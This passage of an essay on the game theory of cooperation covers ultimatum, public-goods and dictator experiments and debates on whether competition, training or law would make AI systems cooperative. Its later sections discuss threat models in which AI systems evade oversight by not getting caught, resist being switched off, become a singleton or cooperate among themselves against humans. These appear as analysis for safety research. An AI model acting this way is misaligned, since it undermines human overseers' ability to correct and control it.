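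Game theory can allow for this variety because the ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria. Suppose the stake is 10 and responders refuse anything below 4. The proposer then does best by offering 4, and a responder offered 4 does best by accepting. The same is true if responders insist on 2 or on 6. In everyday life, neighbours meet again, so a threat to refuse low offers is credible. People may bring the resulting norm into the experiment, even though a responder who will never meet the proposer again gains nothing there by refusing.

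A society's average offer varied with how much its people depend on cooperation outside the family and how involved they are in markets. In their first report, Henrich and colleagues calculated that these two factors explained 68% of the variation between societies. In the fuller report, with a revised measure of market involvement and an adjustment for the number of predictors, the figure was 47%. That figure was calculated from subjective rankings, which the field researchers made by standing in a line, comparing their societies with their neighbours', and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Offers also varied a great deal within societies, and a person's society explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. The researchers could not tell whether markets make people fairer or fairness helps markets to grow.

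Proposers might have been generous only because they feared a refusal. For nine societies, Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned a proposer the most. The average offer was higher than this estimate in all nine, though in about half the difference could have been due to chance. Caution explains much of the gap. Proposers did not know what others would refuse, and if they assumed the worst, they would have offered roughly what they did. The Mapuche of Chile, for example, offered 33.5% on average, and the best offer under the most pessimistic estimate was 33%. Caution does not explain the offers of the Tsimane or the Aché, who refused nothing.

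### Punishment in public-goods games

In a *public-goods game*, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) put 240 students into groups of four and gave each player 20 units per round. Each unit paid in returned 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, who therefore lost 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 units. A player who kept all 20 while the other three contributed everything ended with 44.

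In half the rounds, players could also punish one another by giving up one unit to take three from someone else, as Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* describes. Five such punishments cost a free rider 15 units, more than the 12 gained by contributing nothing. No two players met twice, so punishers could not benefit if the person they punished behaved better afterwards. About 84% of the students still punished somebody at least once. Contributions rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they could not. Nearly 40% of players contributed everything in the final round with punishment, while nearly 60% contributed nothing in the final round without it.

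The experiment supports the claim that sanctions keep cooperation going, but the sanctions themselves are hard to explain. If players cared only about their own money, nobody would punish or contribute in equilibrium.

Some of the contributions may also be mistakes. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play with computers that could not benefit from their contributions. People contributed in much the same way as they did with human partners, which suggests that many had misunderstood the game. Confusion explains the punishment less easily, since people mostly punished those who had contributed less than average.

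People sometimes punish cooperators too. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same kind of game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. This time, groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Players in every city punished free riders, but in some cities they were just as harsh toward people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Punishment of these contributors was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of players' money, depending on the city. In some cities punishment did not increase cooperation.

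Revenge seems to be one reason people punish generous contributors. Players who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish generous contributors in the next, perhaps because they guessed that those contributors had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of cooperators in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against behaviour such as tax evasion. The game's rules and the available punishments were the same in every city, so the differences between cities fit Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise both good and bad norms. These differences also make it hard to argue that people who can punish one another will cooperate.

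### Conventions that nobody planned

All these experiments studied people who already had norms, but in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015) watched new ones form. They recruited people online and placed them in networks of 24 to 96 players. In each round, a program paired players, showed both partners the same photograph of a face and asked each to name it. Partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players couldn't see what the rest of the network was doing and earned nothing for wider agreement.

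In an experiment where players had to coordinate on a name for a face, different parts of the network settled on different names when players had only a few fixed neighbours. When the program drew partners at random from the whole group, a single name eventually became dominant. As theories of equilibrium selection predict, this happened without a leader or central source of information. But naming a face is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a side of the road. Nobody gains by using a different name from their partner, so we can learn little from the experiment about norms that people are tempted to break.

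Centola and three colleagues (2018) then tested how stable such conventions are, in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. After a group had agreed on a name, accomplices of the experimenters joined and insisted on a different one. The group switched to the new name if the accomplices made up more than about a quarter of it, and otherwise kept the old one.

### Moral rules in sixty societies

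In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested whether moral rules around the world solve the problems that game theorists study. Based on these problems, they predicted that people would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They then searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about these behaviours. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed he was not afraid of the owner.

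Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the survey to another 196 societies in *Moral Universals* (2024), using software that counts morally relevant words. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, although counting words is a crude way to tell what people approve of.

These results show that people nearly everywhere value cooperation, but not that morality consists only of cooperation, because the researchers did not look for other kinds of rules, such as those about forbidden foods. The categories are also broad enough to include unjust rules. A slave who obeys his master counts as deferring to a superior, and a neighbour who returns a runaway slave counts as respecting property.

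### Giving with nothing to gain

The *dictator game* is the ultimatum game except that the second player has to accept whatever division the first player chooses. A selfish player would give nothing. Henrich and colleagues report that the Orma of Kenya gave 31% on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. These gifts were 60% to 86% as large as the same societies' offers in the ultimatum game, so most of the generosity remained without the threat of refusal.

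But giving in this game is easy to disrupt. John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, found that 71% of players gave something in the usual version. When he also let players take up to five dollars from the other player, only 10% gave anything. Perhaps many players give in the usual version because their only other option is to give nothing, and they don't want to look mean.

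Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to dismiss in this way. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and three colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with the equivalent of about $13. Selfish employees would have reported the wallets with money less often, because those were worth more to keep. However, the person handing in each wallet had seen the employee accept it, so fear of being caught could have played some part.

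People also help others who can never repay them. Every year, some people give a kidney to a stranger, accepting surgery and a small risk of death. Some may enjoy being admired for it, but the admiration also needs explaining if the recipient can do nothing for the admirers. Such donors are rare, and they show only that people are capable of this kind of concern.

### Moral change and the end of slavery

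Game theory can explain some moral changes well. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, largely because men would not marry women with unbound feet. A family that stopped alone would harm its daughter's marriage prospects. Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) describes how reformers founded associations whose members promised neither to bind their daughters' feet nor to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This changed the payoffs for members. In one rural area south of Beijing, the practice went from nearly universal in 1889 to almost extinct in 1919.

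The abolition of slavery is harder to explain, because most of the people who abolished it were not the people it hurt. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when it stopped being profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that suppressing the Atlantic trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for 60 years.

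Payoffs mattered in the abolition of slavery. Enslaved people revolted in Haiti in 1791 and Jamaica in 1831, which made slavery more expensive and dangerous to maintain. But most of the hundreds of thousands of Britons who signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792 had no revolt to fear and nothing to gain from freeing anyone. An equilibrium account can explain why slavery lasted so long and why opposition grew quickly once it had become respectable, but not why the first opponents objected.

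### What could explain the rest

Byrnes's answer is that people have innate social drives. He argued in an online discussion that people seek revenge because they have a burning desire for it, not because they have worked out that it will be useful, and that some pursue it even when it ruins everything else they want. He thinks evolution gave people this and other drives, such as guilt and affection, because they suited life in small hunter-gatherer groups. Game theory may then explain why evolution favoured the drives, but people act on them without calculating, often when there is nothing to gain.

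The experiments offer some support. The students Fehr and Gächter studied said they would be very angry with a free rider, and Henrich and colleagues note that people who refuse money in ultimatum games usually say they did so deliberately and cared about something other than money. Players who took revenge on generous contributors wasted their own money and discouraged the people who were enriching them.

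The other participant in Byrnes's discussion accepted that anger and empathy are innate, but thought that people learn most of the rest. On this view, revenge combines anger with planning, and guilt combines regret with empathy. Byrnes was open to a short list of basic drives, but sceptical that any simple theory would cover all the social emotions.

Studies of children suggest that both nature and learning shape cooperation and fairness. In *The roots of cooperation*, Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2024) tested 929 children aged three to six in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that even three-year-olds adjusted their cooperation to what the other player did. But in earlier bargaining experiments that Henrich and colleagues cite, young children played selfishly and became gradually fairer until about age 22.

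Even if compassion is innate, it may not be why most people behave decently. Responding to Byrnes's example of the distant aliens, a commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and argued that police and dependence on others do more than compassion to prevent serious harm. Byrnes agreed, and he cites human kindness as proof that such concern is possible, without claiming that it is common or reliable.

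Another explanation is that generosity towards strangers is a misfiring instinct. Our ancestors seldom met people they would never see again, so they may have evolved to treat everyone as a possible future partner. Andrew Delton and three colleagues (2011) modelled this in *Evolution of Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Can Explain Human Generosity in One-Shot Encounters*. The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows how it could work, if δ = 0.9 and the partner plays tit-for-tat. When the two will keep meeting, always defecting earns 12 and cooperating earns 20, so defecting loses 8. When they will never meet again, cooperating loses only 1. If p is the probability that they will keep meeting, cooperating is better on average when 8p > 1 − p, or p > 1/9. Selection could therefore favour people who cooperate even when they will probably never see the other person again.

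Henrich and colleagues doubt that their players mistook the games for repeated ones, but they rely on experiments in advanced economies, where players understood the ultimatum game very well. People in small-scale societies might have seen it differently. An instinct can also misfire without a false belief, just as people enjoy diet drinks although they know that the sweetness brings no calories. Misfiring of this kind would explain where Byrnes's drives came from, so the two accounts are compatible. Misfiring has more trouble explaining the differences between societies. The Machiguenga deal mainly with people they know, so an instinct to treat strangers like neighbours should have made them generous, but they were among the least generous players in the study.

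Competition between groups could account for both the generosity and the variety, if groups with better norms grew at the expense of others. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of a 2006 experiment in which people could choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. In five of seven European laboratories, most people joined the group with sanctions, and they cooperated and earned more on average. The results in the other two laboratories were weaker but in the same direction. It is unclear whether the result would hold in cities where players punish cooperators. Competition between groups favours kindness towards fellow members, so it does little to explain a campaign to free people on another continent.

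Explicit reasoning, which Millidge thinks extends people's instincts to new cases, could explain such a campaign better. Byrnes replied that Millidge overstates how far reasoning departs from instinct, because every moral movement appeals to something people already find moving, whether compassion, justice or spite. The British abolitionists' best-known emblem, a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", fits both accounts because it combines an argument from consistency with an appeal to feelings people already had about their brothers. Slavery's defenders also reasoned, from scripture and from theories about race, and for a long time they persuaded more people.

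## The view that competition among AI systems would produce cooperative values

Instinct, learning, rivalry between groups and explicit reasoning all seem to have helped make people cooperative. Millidge traces all of them to competition in his December 2025 keynote in San Diego. He argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats exist because groups of cooperators beat lone rivals, and that competition among many AI systems might produce values people would recognise.

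The argument applies only to "AI polytheism", one of the futures he considers, in which perhaps trillions of AI systems compete and none can dominate the rest. In "AI monotheism", one system improves itself until it becomes a *singleton*, an agent more powerful than all others together. The outcome then depends on whether its designers gave it good values, because nobody can restrain it afterwards. He thinks polytheism is the more likely starting point, because runaway self-improvement would require the returns to greater intelligence not to diminish, and most things have diminishing returns.

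### From competition to kindness

Millidge starts from the familiar theory that when groups compete, those that deter cheats outlast those that don't. He adds that many human drives exist to support this cooperation. Affection leads animals to help friends who will later help them, and anger makes people punish cheats. He even defends envy, because it turns people against anyone who is becoming too powerful to need the others' cooperation. Since many mammals seem to have similar drives, he doubts that human values are as specific to humans as people often assume.

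In his account, culture then builds on the drives with ideas such as duty, honour, justice and piety, which spread the rules that keep a society cooperating and become more abstract with each generation. Liberalism is a later invention of the same kind that lets people trade and work together despite religious disagreements. He notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. None of this requires a human body, so he expects that societies of AI systems might invent similar things, much as evolution has produced eyes many times.

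AI systems would also have a head start, since language models already learn human culture from what people have written. Millidge thinks this makes alignment much easier than if engineers had to copy human drives, which would require working out how the brain's reward system operates. He wouldn't want to copy all of those drives, because many are selfish.

The weak point of this view is its assumption that cooperation would lead to values humans recognise. One commenter on the keynote says that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another describes affection as a spectrum, from an animal merely associating certain companions with food to human friendship, with its rituals, emotions and loyalties. Selection might favour such associations without ever producing friendship.

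The evidence from mammals doesn't settle this, because mammals are related and may have inherited their affections from common ancestors that cared for their young. Cooperation did evolve separately in ants and bees, but a worker ant's devotion to the colony looks little like friendship. Byrnes argues that a strategic enough AI could get all the benefits of friendship without caring about anyone.

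### Plankton, hawks and doves

Millidge is partly replying to *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a symbol of competition that forces everyone to give up what they value. A factory owner who pays good wages, for example, may lose customers to one who doesn't. AI systems could copy themselves so quickly that each would soon earn barely enough to keep running. Any system that then spent money on something other than survival and copying would go out of business. Eventually, only identical systems devoted to growth would remain.

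Millidge replies that living things have competed under such conditions for billions of years, and the result is enormous variety. Plankton all live on sunlight in much the same water, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it cannot be the best at everything. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. The more common a species becomes, the more other species gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, and Millidge compares it to weaker powers uniting against one that threatens to dominate them.

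Ecologists have found the variety of plankton harder to explain than this suggests. In *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961), G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed that conditions in the water change before any one species could outcompete the others. If he was right, the variety depends partly on these changes and might not last in a stable environment.

Frequency-dependent selection can also maintain variety without producing kindness, because it can preserve bullies as well as peaceful types. In the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, two animals meet over food worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk takes everything from a dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning 2 or suffering an injury worth −4, so they average −1. If hawks make up a share x of the population, they average −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x, and doves average 1 − x. These are equal when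 x = 1/2. If hawks become rarer than that, they do better than doves and recover, so half the population stays aggressive indefinitely.

Millidge's better evidence is that harsh competition produced humans with human values, which is hard to explain if such competition strips away all values. He also denies that values depend on slack, meaning spare resources that free someone from competitive pressure. He says slack mostly lets behaviour drift at random, and most random changes are for the worse. Britain's costly campaign against the slave trade suggests that slack does matter, because a country on the edge of starvation could hardly have afforded it. Competition may have given people the capacity for compassion, while wealth allowed them to extend it to strangers overseas.

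### What the argument requires

Cooperative values do not evolve everywhere, and Millidge names six conditions for them. He isn't sure that AI systems would meet them all.

The agents need *roughly equal power*, because a dictator has no need to cooperate. Millidge worries that gaps in capability may grow until one system becomes a singleton, but he notes that a system can be more powerful than any other without being more powerful than all the others together. Suppose one system has a strength of 5 and nine others have a strength of 1 each. Any six of the nine can defeat it if they act together. But the strong system could also recruit three of them, giving its side a strength of 8 against 6, and share the gains with only those three. So coalitions can prevent one system from ruling alone and still leave some systems unprotected.

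They also need *positive-sum dealings*, in which both sides can gain. People want many different things, so they can usually find something to trade. An AI system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples have less to offer each other, and since neither ages, they could keep fighting for a very long time. They might still avoid war. Suppose the first controls 99% of all resources and the second 1%, a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and each side's chance of winning equals its share. If they fight, the first can expect to end up with 79.2% of the original resources and the second with 0.8%. One commenter suggests that they could instead merge into one system that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, which would leave both better off.

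A third condition is that agents can cheat and deceive, so that *preventing defection* remains a problem, one that much of human morality exists to solve. If AI systems could read one another's minds, they might cooperate perfectly without needing honesty as a virtue. Millidge thinks many human values would then disappear, "although maybe this is good". It might be good for those systems, but people who can't read their minds would still want them to be honest.

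He expects AI systems to do better than people on *memory and reputation* and on *communication*, but he is unsure what counts as an agent. Theories of cooperation assume that players are separate and stay the same from one round to the next, but AI systems can merge and copy themselves. A system that has cheated could pass its gains to a copy with a new name and a clean record, or use a thousand copies to vouch for it. Copying might also make reputations more informative, because if copies share a disposition, one copy's cheating is evidence that the others would cheat too. Copies that deal mainly with one another also have the assortment that lets cooperation spread even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. That would favour cooperation within a family of copies, though not necessarily between families.

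The last condition is *limited computation*. The rules of thumb that Millidge calls amortised are useful only to agents for whom working out every case takes too much computation. Suppose that stealing is worthwhile in one case out of fifty and then gains the thief 10. A thief who checks every opportunity gains 0.2 per check on average, before subtracting the effort of checking. If that effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.5, it is better never to steal. If computing becomes a hundred times more efficient, the loss falls to 0.005, and it is better to calculate each time. Millidge imagines that very capable systems might do this constantly. They would have something like a civilisation but no values in the moral philosopher's sense, although they might always calculate that cooperating is best.

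More computing power might not eliminate rules of thumb, because calculating the best action becomes harder as everyone else becomes cleverer. A thief, for example, has to predict how the victim, witnesses and future partners will react, and they would have more computing power too.

Weak evidence suggests that longer reasoning can displace cooperative habits. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how language models answered a poll that spread on social media. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If most people press blue, everyone survives; otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Models that answered quickly often chose blue. Models chose red more often when they reasoned at length, since anyone who presses red survives whatever the others do. Choosing red isn't necessarily selfish, because everyone would also survive if everyone chose it, though that requires unanimity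 rather than the majority needed for blue. Agarwal calls the quick answers "cached social policies", much like Millidge's rules of thumb, and cautions that small changes in wording altered the models' answers.

### Why AI systems might cooperate better than people

Despite these doubts, Millidge thinks AI systems may cooperate better than humans do. They might share their internal states directly instead of having to put their thoughts into language, as people do. They could also remember what others did sixty years ago. And if they expect to exist indefinitely, there is no last round in which cheating is safe. He adds that wiser agents might see that most wars leave both sides worse off.

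AI systems that can inspect one another's code could sustain cooperation even in a single round. Suppose each player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma submits a program that reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

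Requiring identical programs is impractical, since a single extra space would cause defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, avoids this problem with a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs can find the proof and cooperate even if their code differs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author, is a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. A commenter on the keynote cites the paper as evidence that Yudkowsky had considered worlds with many AI systems. The commenter suspects that such systems would cooperate so well that they would look to humans like a single agent.

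Today's models can already do a little of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models could predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate. Vincent Conitzer, in his talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, also expects that some differences between AI systems and people might help the systems avoid tragedies of the commons. But the programs in open-source games are written in readable instructions, while a neural network consists of billions of numbers whose meaning researchers only partly understand. An AI system would also have to check that the network it was shown is the one actually in use.

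Millidge's most speculative idea is that cooperation could lead AI systems to merge. He argues that the ancient Egyptians never conquered the world, even though each conquest brought resources for the next, because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want his throne and tax collectors who might keep the taxes. An AI system could instead send copies of itself, with the same goals and in constant contact with it. He compares the result to the evolution of animals from single cells, and calls such merged systems super-minds.

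A super-mind that everyone joined would again be a singleton. Millidge hopes it would have better values than one that seized power, because minds would join only if it offered them something they wanted. He suggests that "mind liberalism" might spread this way. But in the paperclips and staples example, the weaker system joins in return for 1%. When parties merge by bargaining, each one's share reflects what it could get without a deal, so a party with no bargaining power may get nothing.

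Super-minds would also face a version of cancer, in which some of their parts start reproducing for their own benefit. Distance would make this harder to prevent. A mind spread around a star would take minutes to send a thought from one side to the other, and a probe sent to a distant galaxy would be on its own for most of its existence. If its goals drifted, its makers would have created a competitor, so they might decide not to send it.

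### Why selection might favour selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that evolution would make AI systems selfish, meaning that they would spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intended to. Natural selection needs only three conditions: differences between individuals, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how well individuals spread. AI systems will meet all three, since companies adapt them to different purposes, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Their generations could also be very short, so selection could change AI systems much faster than it changes animals.

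He expects selection to weaken moral restraints. Some firms might tell their systems never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The second kind can do everything the first kind can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose the two kinds start out equally common and the second leaves 10% more copies per generation. After 50 generations, it is about 117 times as common as the first, even though no one intended to produce lawbreakers.

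The example also shows how inspection could prevent this. If inspectors find and remove at least one in eleven of the less scrupulous systems in each generation, the advantage disappears, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. Millidge's argument relies on this kind of policing. Hendrycks doubts that it would last, because firms and armies that stop to check their systems risk falling behind those that don't, and years without an accident make oversight seem like a waste of money.

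When people choose which AI systems spread, selection need not favour systems that are selfish towards them. Dog breeders made dogs friendlier by choosing which ones had puppies, and customers might make AI systems friendlier by choosing which ones to use. Hendrycks acknowledges that useful systems will spread, but people can select only for what they can observe. A system that only seems useful may spread just as well, and so may one that is too embedded in a business to switch off. People would also lose this influence once AI systems designed their successors.

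He then considers whether the mechanisms that made humans cooperative would protect people from AI. Reciprocity would work only while people had something to offer, and selection for helping relatives or one's own group might lead AI systems to favour one another. He sees more promise in deliberate incentives, in giving AI systems something like a conscience, and in coalitions that stop any one system from dominating.

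Hendrycks and Millidge therefore disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems might reciprocate among themselves. In the comments on his keynote, Millidge agrees that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness, and says only that it can and that it did in human evolution. He still thinks cooperation may be "a fairly large attractor", an outcome that many starting points lead to. But he concedes that this cooperation need not include humans or resemble what people consider good.

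That concession greatly weakens the keynote's claim about human safety, and Millidge says he has no good answers about what people should do. He suggests making as many AI systems as possible friendly to humans, so that they can band together against those that aren't. Their values needn't be identical if they overlap enough. He also hopes that brain implants will let people take part in AI society. All of this requires people to shape AI systems deliberately before competition does. One commenter expects that humans in such a world would die before the interesting cooperation begins.

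### Rivals that want only to grow

Even solving technical alignment might not be enough. In his 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the people who do the work from the values the work serves. When a parent hires a guard to protect a child, the guard does the work but serves the parent's values. Human values could likewise guide the future even if human workers were far less productive than machines.

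Carlsmith also separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. The first is an arms race, in which every side would prefer that all of them spent less on weapons. This gives them a reason to negotiate, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they will. The second, which is harder, is a rival whose values give it a competitive advantage. Often values make no difference to competitiveness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips can pursue the same strategy until they have won, and differ only in what they do afterwards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the idea that this holds in general the *strategy-stealing assumption*.

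This view fails against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that value growth for its own sake. They might burn up each galaxy they reach to get to the next one slightly sooner. Even a paperclip maximiser would regard that as a waste and might agree to a treaty against it, but locusts have no reason to sign because they want to burn galaxies.

Small differences in growth rates compound. Suppose that an agent's wealth grows by 10% a year if it reinvests everything, and that a kinder agent's grows by only 9% because it spends some of its wealth on art, leisure and the care of the weak. If they start with equal wealth, the first agent will have about 2.5 times as much as the kinder one after a century, and more than 9,000 times as much after a thousand years if growth could continue that long. The kinder agent could copy this strategy by saving everything until the competition was over, but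 it can't postpone protecting people who are alive now.

Carlsmith mentions other disadvantages. An agent that refuses to lie has fewer options than one that doesn't, and an agent that wants its successors to share its values has to spend resources to ensure they do. He is also unconvinced by the historical success of liberal societies, because a century or so of human politics is weak evidence about which strategies would win among very different agents.

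He allows that a world of locusts could have some value. They would need great intelligence to keep competing, consciousness might come with intelligence, and they might find cooperation useful. But he doubts that they would be kind to the weak, since people often aren't. He thinks unrestrained competition is too likely to end badly to be acceptable, but he warns that a power strong enough to restrain it could be tyrannical or could stop all progress.

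Millidge's plankton example does little to answer this, because a world of growth-seeking systems might be as varied as the ocean and still contain none that cared about anyone. A speaker in SayIt's *2025-10-20 Conversation with plex* (2025) raises the related problem that communities that spend resources on what they value may gradually lose to those that hoard them, unless a body with authority over all of them can punish defectors. In Millidge's world of many AI systems, a coalition might punish defectors, but it would face the second-order free-rider problem.

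### Raising AI systems in groups

If competition doesn't reliably produce good values, developers might design training environments that do. Emmett Shear, who co-founded Twitch, is trying this at Softmax, a start-up he founded with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. According to Core Memory's *Emmett Shear is back with Softmax*, he believes that general principles govern alignment in any group of learning agents, from ant colonies to the cells of a body.

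Softmax's *Scaling alignment* calls this "organic alignment". Members of a group who depend on one another come to share the goal of helping the group flourish, as liver cells and muscle cells do despite their different jobs. The company thinks controlling AI systems through rules or orders works well while they are weak but fails once they are clever enough to see where the rules are wrong. It plans to train small groups of AI agents in simple game-like worlds. If a group learns to act as one agent, it can combine with other groups into a larger one, and Softmax hopes to repeat this until AI systems can align with people in the same way.

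The process would also have to keep working as the systems become more capable. In an exchange reproduced in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic*, Shear claims that once agents are in a "shared attractor basin", getting smarter helps them stay aligned. An attractor basin is like a bowl in which a ball rolls back to the bottom after a small push. But greater intelligence helps an agent get whatever it already wants. It would keep an agent loyal to the group if the agent valued the group for its own sake, and could help the agent leave if it had been cooperating only for the benefits.

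Agarwal, writing for Softmax, explains why reading about cooperation might not be enough. Language models learned some programming from published code, but improved a great deal when developers trained them on problems and gave them feedback on whether their programs worked. Agarwal proposes training social skills similarly, by having AI agents bargain, form coalitions and repair broken trust in environments where those actions have consequences. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, relatedly argues that developers usually train AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, when in fact the world changes once people start using the system. The paper concludes that AI has to take part in equilibrium selection.

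Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a test the company built for such skills. In its first game, AI agents run a colony on an asteroid and defend it against a swarm of hostile machines. The agents can communicate only through movements and a few symbols, and each team gets a collective score. The researchers assign agents to teams at random so that they can estimate how much each agent improves its team's results. The company said it would add human players later. It has since retired the software for this game in favour of a new platform, according to PyPI's *cogames*. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* now invites people and their coding agents to compete in leagues of multiplayer games.

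Softmax aims for more than teamwork. It lists an interview with Shear titled *Building AI That Actually Cares* under *Media*. The benchmark cannot show whether the agents care, because an agent that helps a teammate also raises its own score.

A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* objects that organically aligned AI systems might regard humans as parasites instead of useful parts of the whole, and that the same process in human societies has produced rulers like Stalin and Mao. Agarwal later acknowledged some of this, noting that cooperative life has also produced cancer, mass slavery and factory farming. In Softmax's own account, organic alignment depends on mutual need, and it isn't clear why AI systems would need people once machines could build and maintain one another.

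## The view that law and trade would protect humans whatever AI systems want

Softmax wants AI systems to care about the groups they belong to. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AI systems care about and more about whether those systems obey the law. He thinks good law could protect people even from AI systems that don't care about them.

### Choosing a country to live in

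In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson says he would choose robots by the criteria people would use to choose a country if they had to emigrate. They would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy what they wanted cheaply and not fear robbery or murder. Hanson thinks two groups overlooked these criteria. When he asked his students in 2009 what sort of robots they would like to have in the future, most wanted robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill, but emigrants wouldn't look for a country full of short, sickly inhabitants. Experts at a workshop he attended were willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Emigrants wouldn't pick a country by reading surveys of its people's values either.

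Hanson distinguishes two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding, so that both sides gain from trade. Later, people will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own. Like someone choosing a country to retire to, they will mainly need robots to respect their property. Hanson thinks this respect could last if robots use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves. The world would be so rich that even a modest income would pay for a comfortable life.

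*Just whose side are you on, robo-traitor?* (2009), a blog post replying to Hanson, calls this a "Kantian republic approach". Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that even a nation of intelligent devils could set up a working state, because good laws would turn their selfish aims against one another. But each of Kant's devils needs protection from all the others, whereas in Hanson's second period AI systems might need protection from one another but hardly from people.

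Whether they would then rob people depends on what robbery costs them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes an initial doubt that law could restrain AI systems far more powerful than people, and a later, partial change of mind. The post begins with the test that taking someone's property seems worthwhile if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is more than the value of anything the owner would produce with it. Suppose a farm is worth 100 to an AI system, seizing it costs 10, and the farmer would grow food worth 20 to the system. Seizing the farm would bring 90, compared with 20 from leaving it alone. Hanson's argument therefore requires a further cost of more than 70, which might arise if robbing people made every AI system's property less secure. That cost would not arise if AI systems could exclude people from the law's protection and keep it for themselves.

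One commenter on Hanson's post asks why engineers who could make robots obey the law couldn't give them other good values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson discusses a version of this hope from the philosopher David Chalmers, who described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those systems built, would always have certain benign values. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to keep specific loyalties under enforced contracts. He says there are many successful historical examples. A commenter there replies that property is itself a social convention. If so, the safety of such payments depends on the institutions behind them.

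Another commenter fears that AI systems would concentrate power in a singleton, and argues that markets have been fair only when something stopped the powerful from cheating. The commenter also asks what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips.

### The law-abiding paperclip maximiser

Matthew Barnett considers such an AI system in an online exchange with Byrnes. It has roughly human-level ability and wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole or killed, the authorities might imprison it or switch it off, and it would then make no paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could make or buy paperclips openly, and Barnett expects it would end up with more than it would through crime. He therefore favours giving AI systems a carefully chosen set of rights. He accepts that this wouldn't restrain a system that valued theft for its own sake, but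 thinks few possible systems have such goals.

Barnett expects such different minds to accept human institutions because people weren't born with these institutions either. In his account, societies arrived at property rights, contract law and banks by trial and error, and kept them because they helped people work together. People came to feel that they ought to honour contracts only afterwards. He thinks innate human motives are mostly more basic, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10. AI systems that face the same coordination problems would then have the same reasons to adopt similar solutions.

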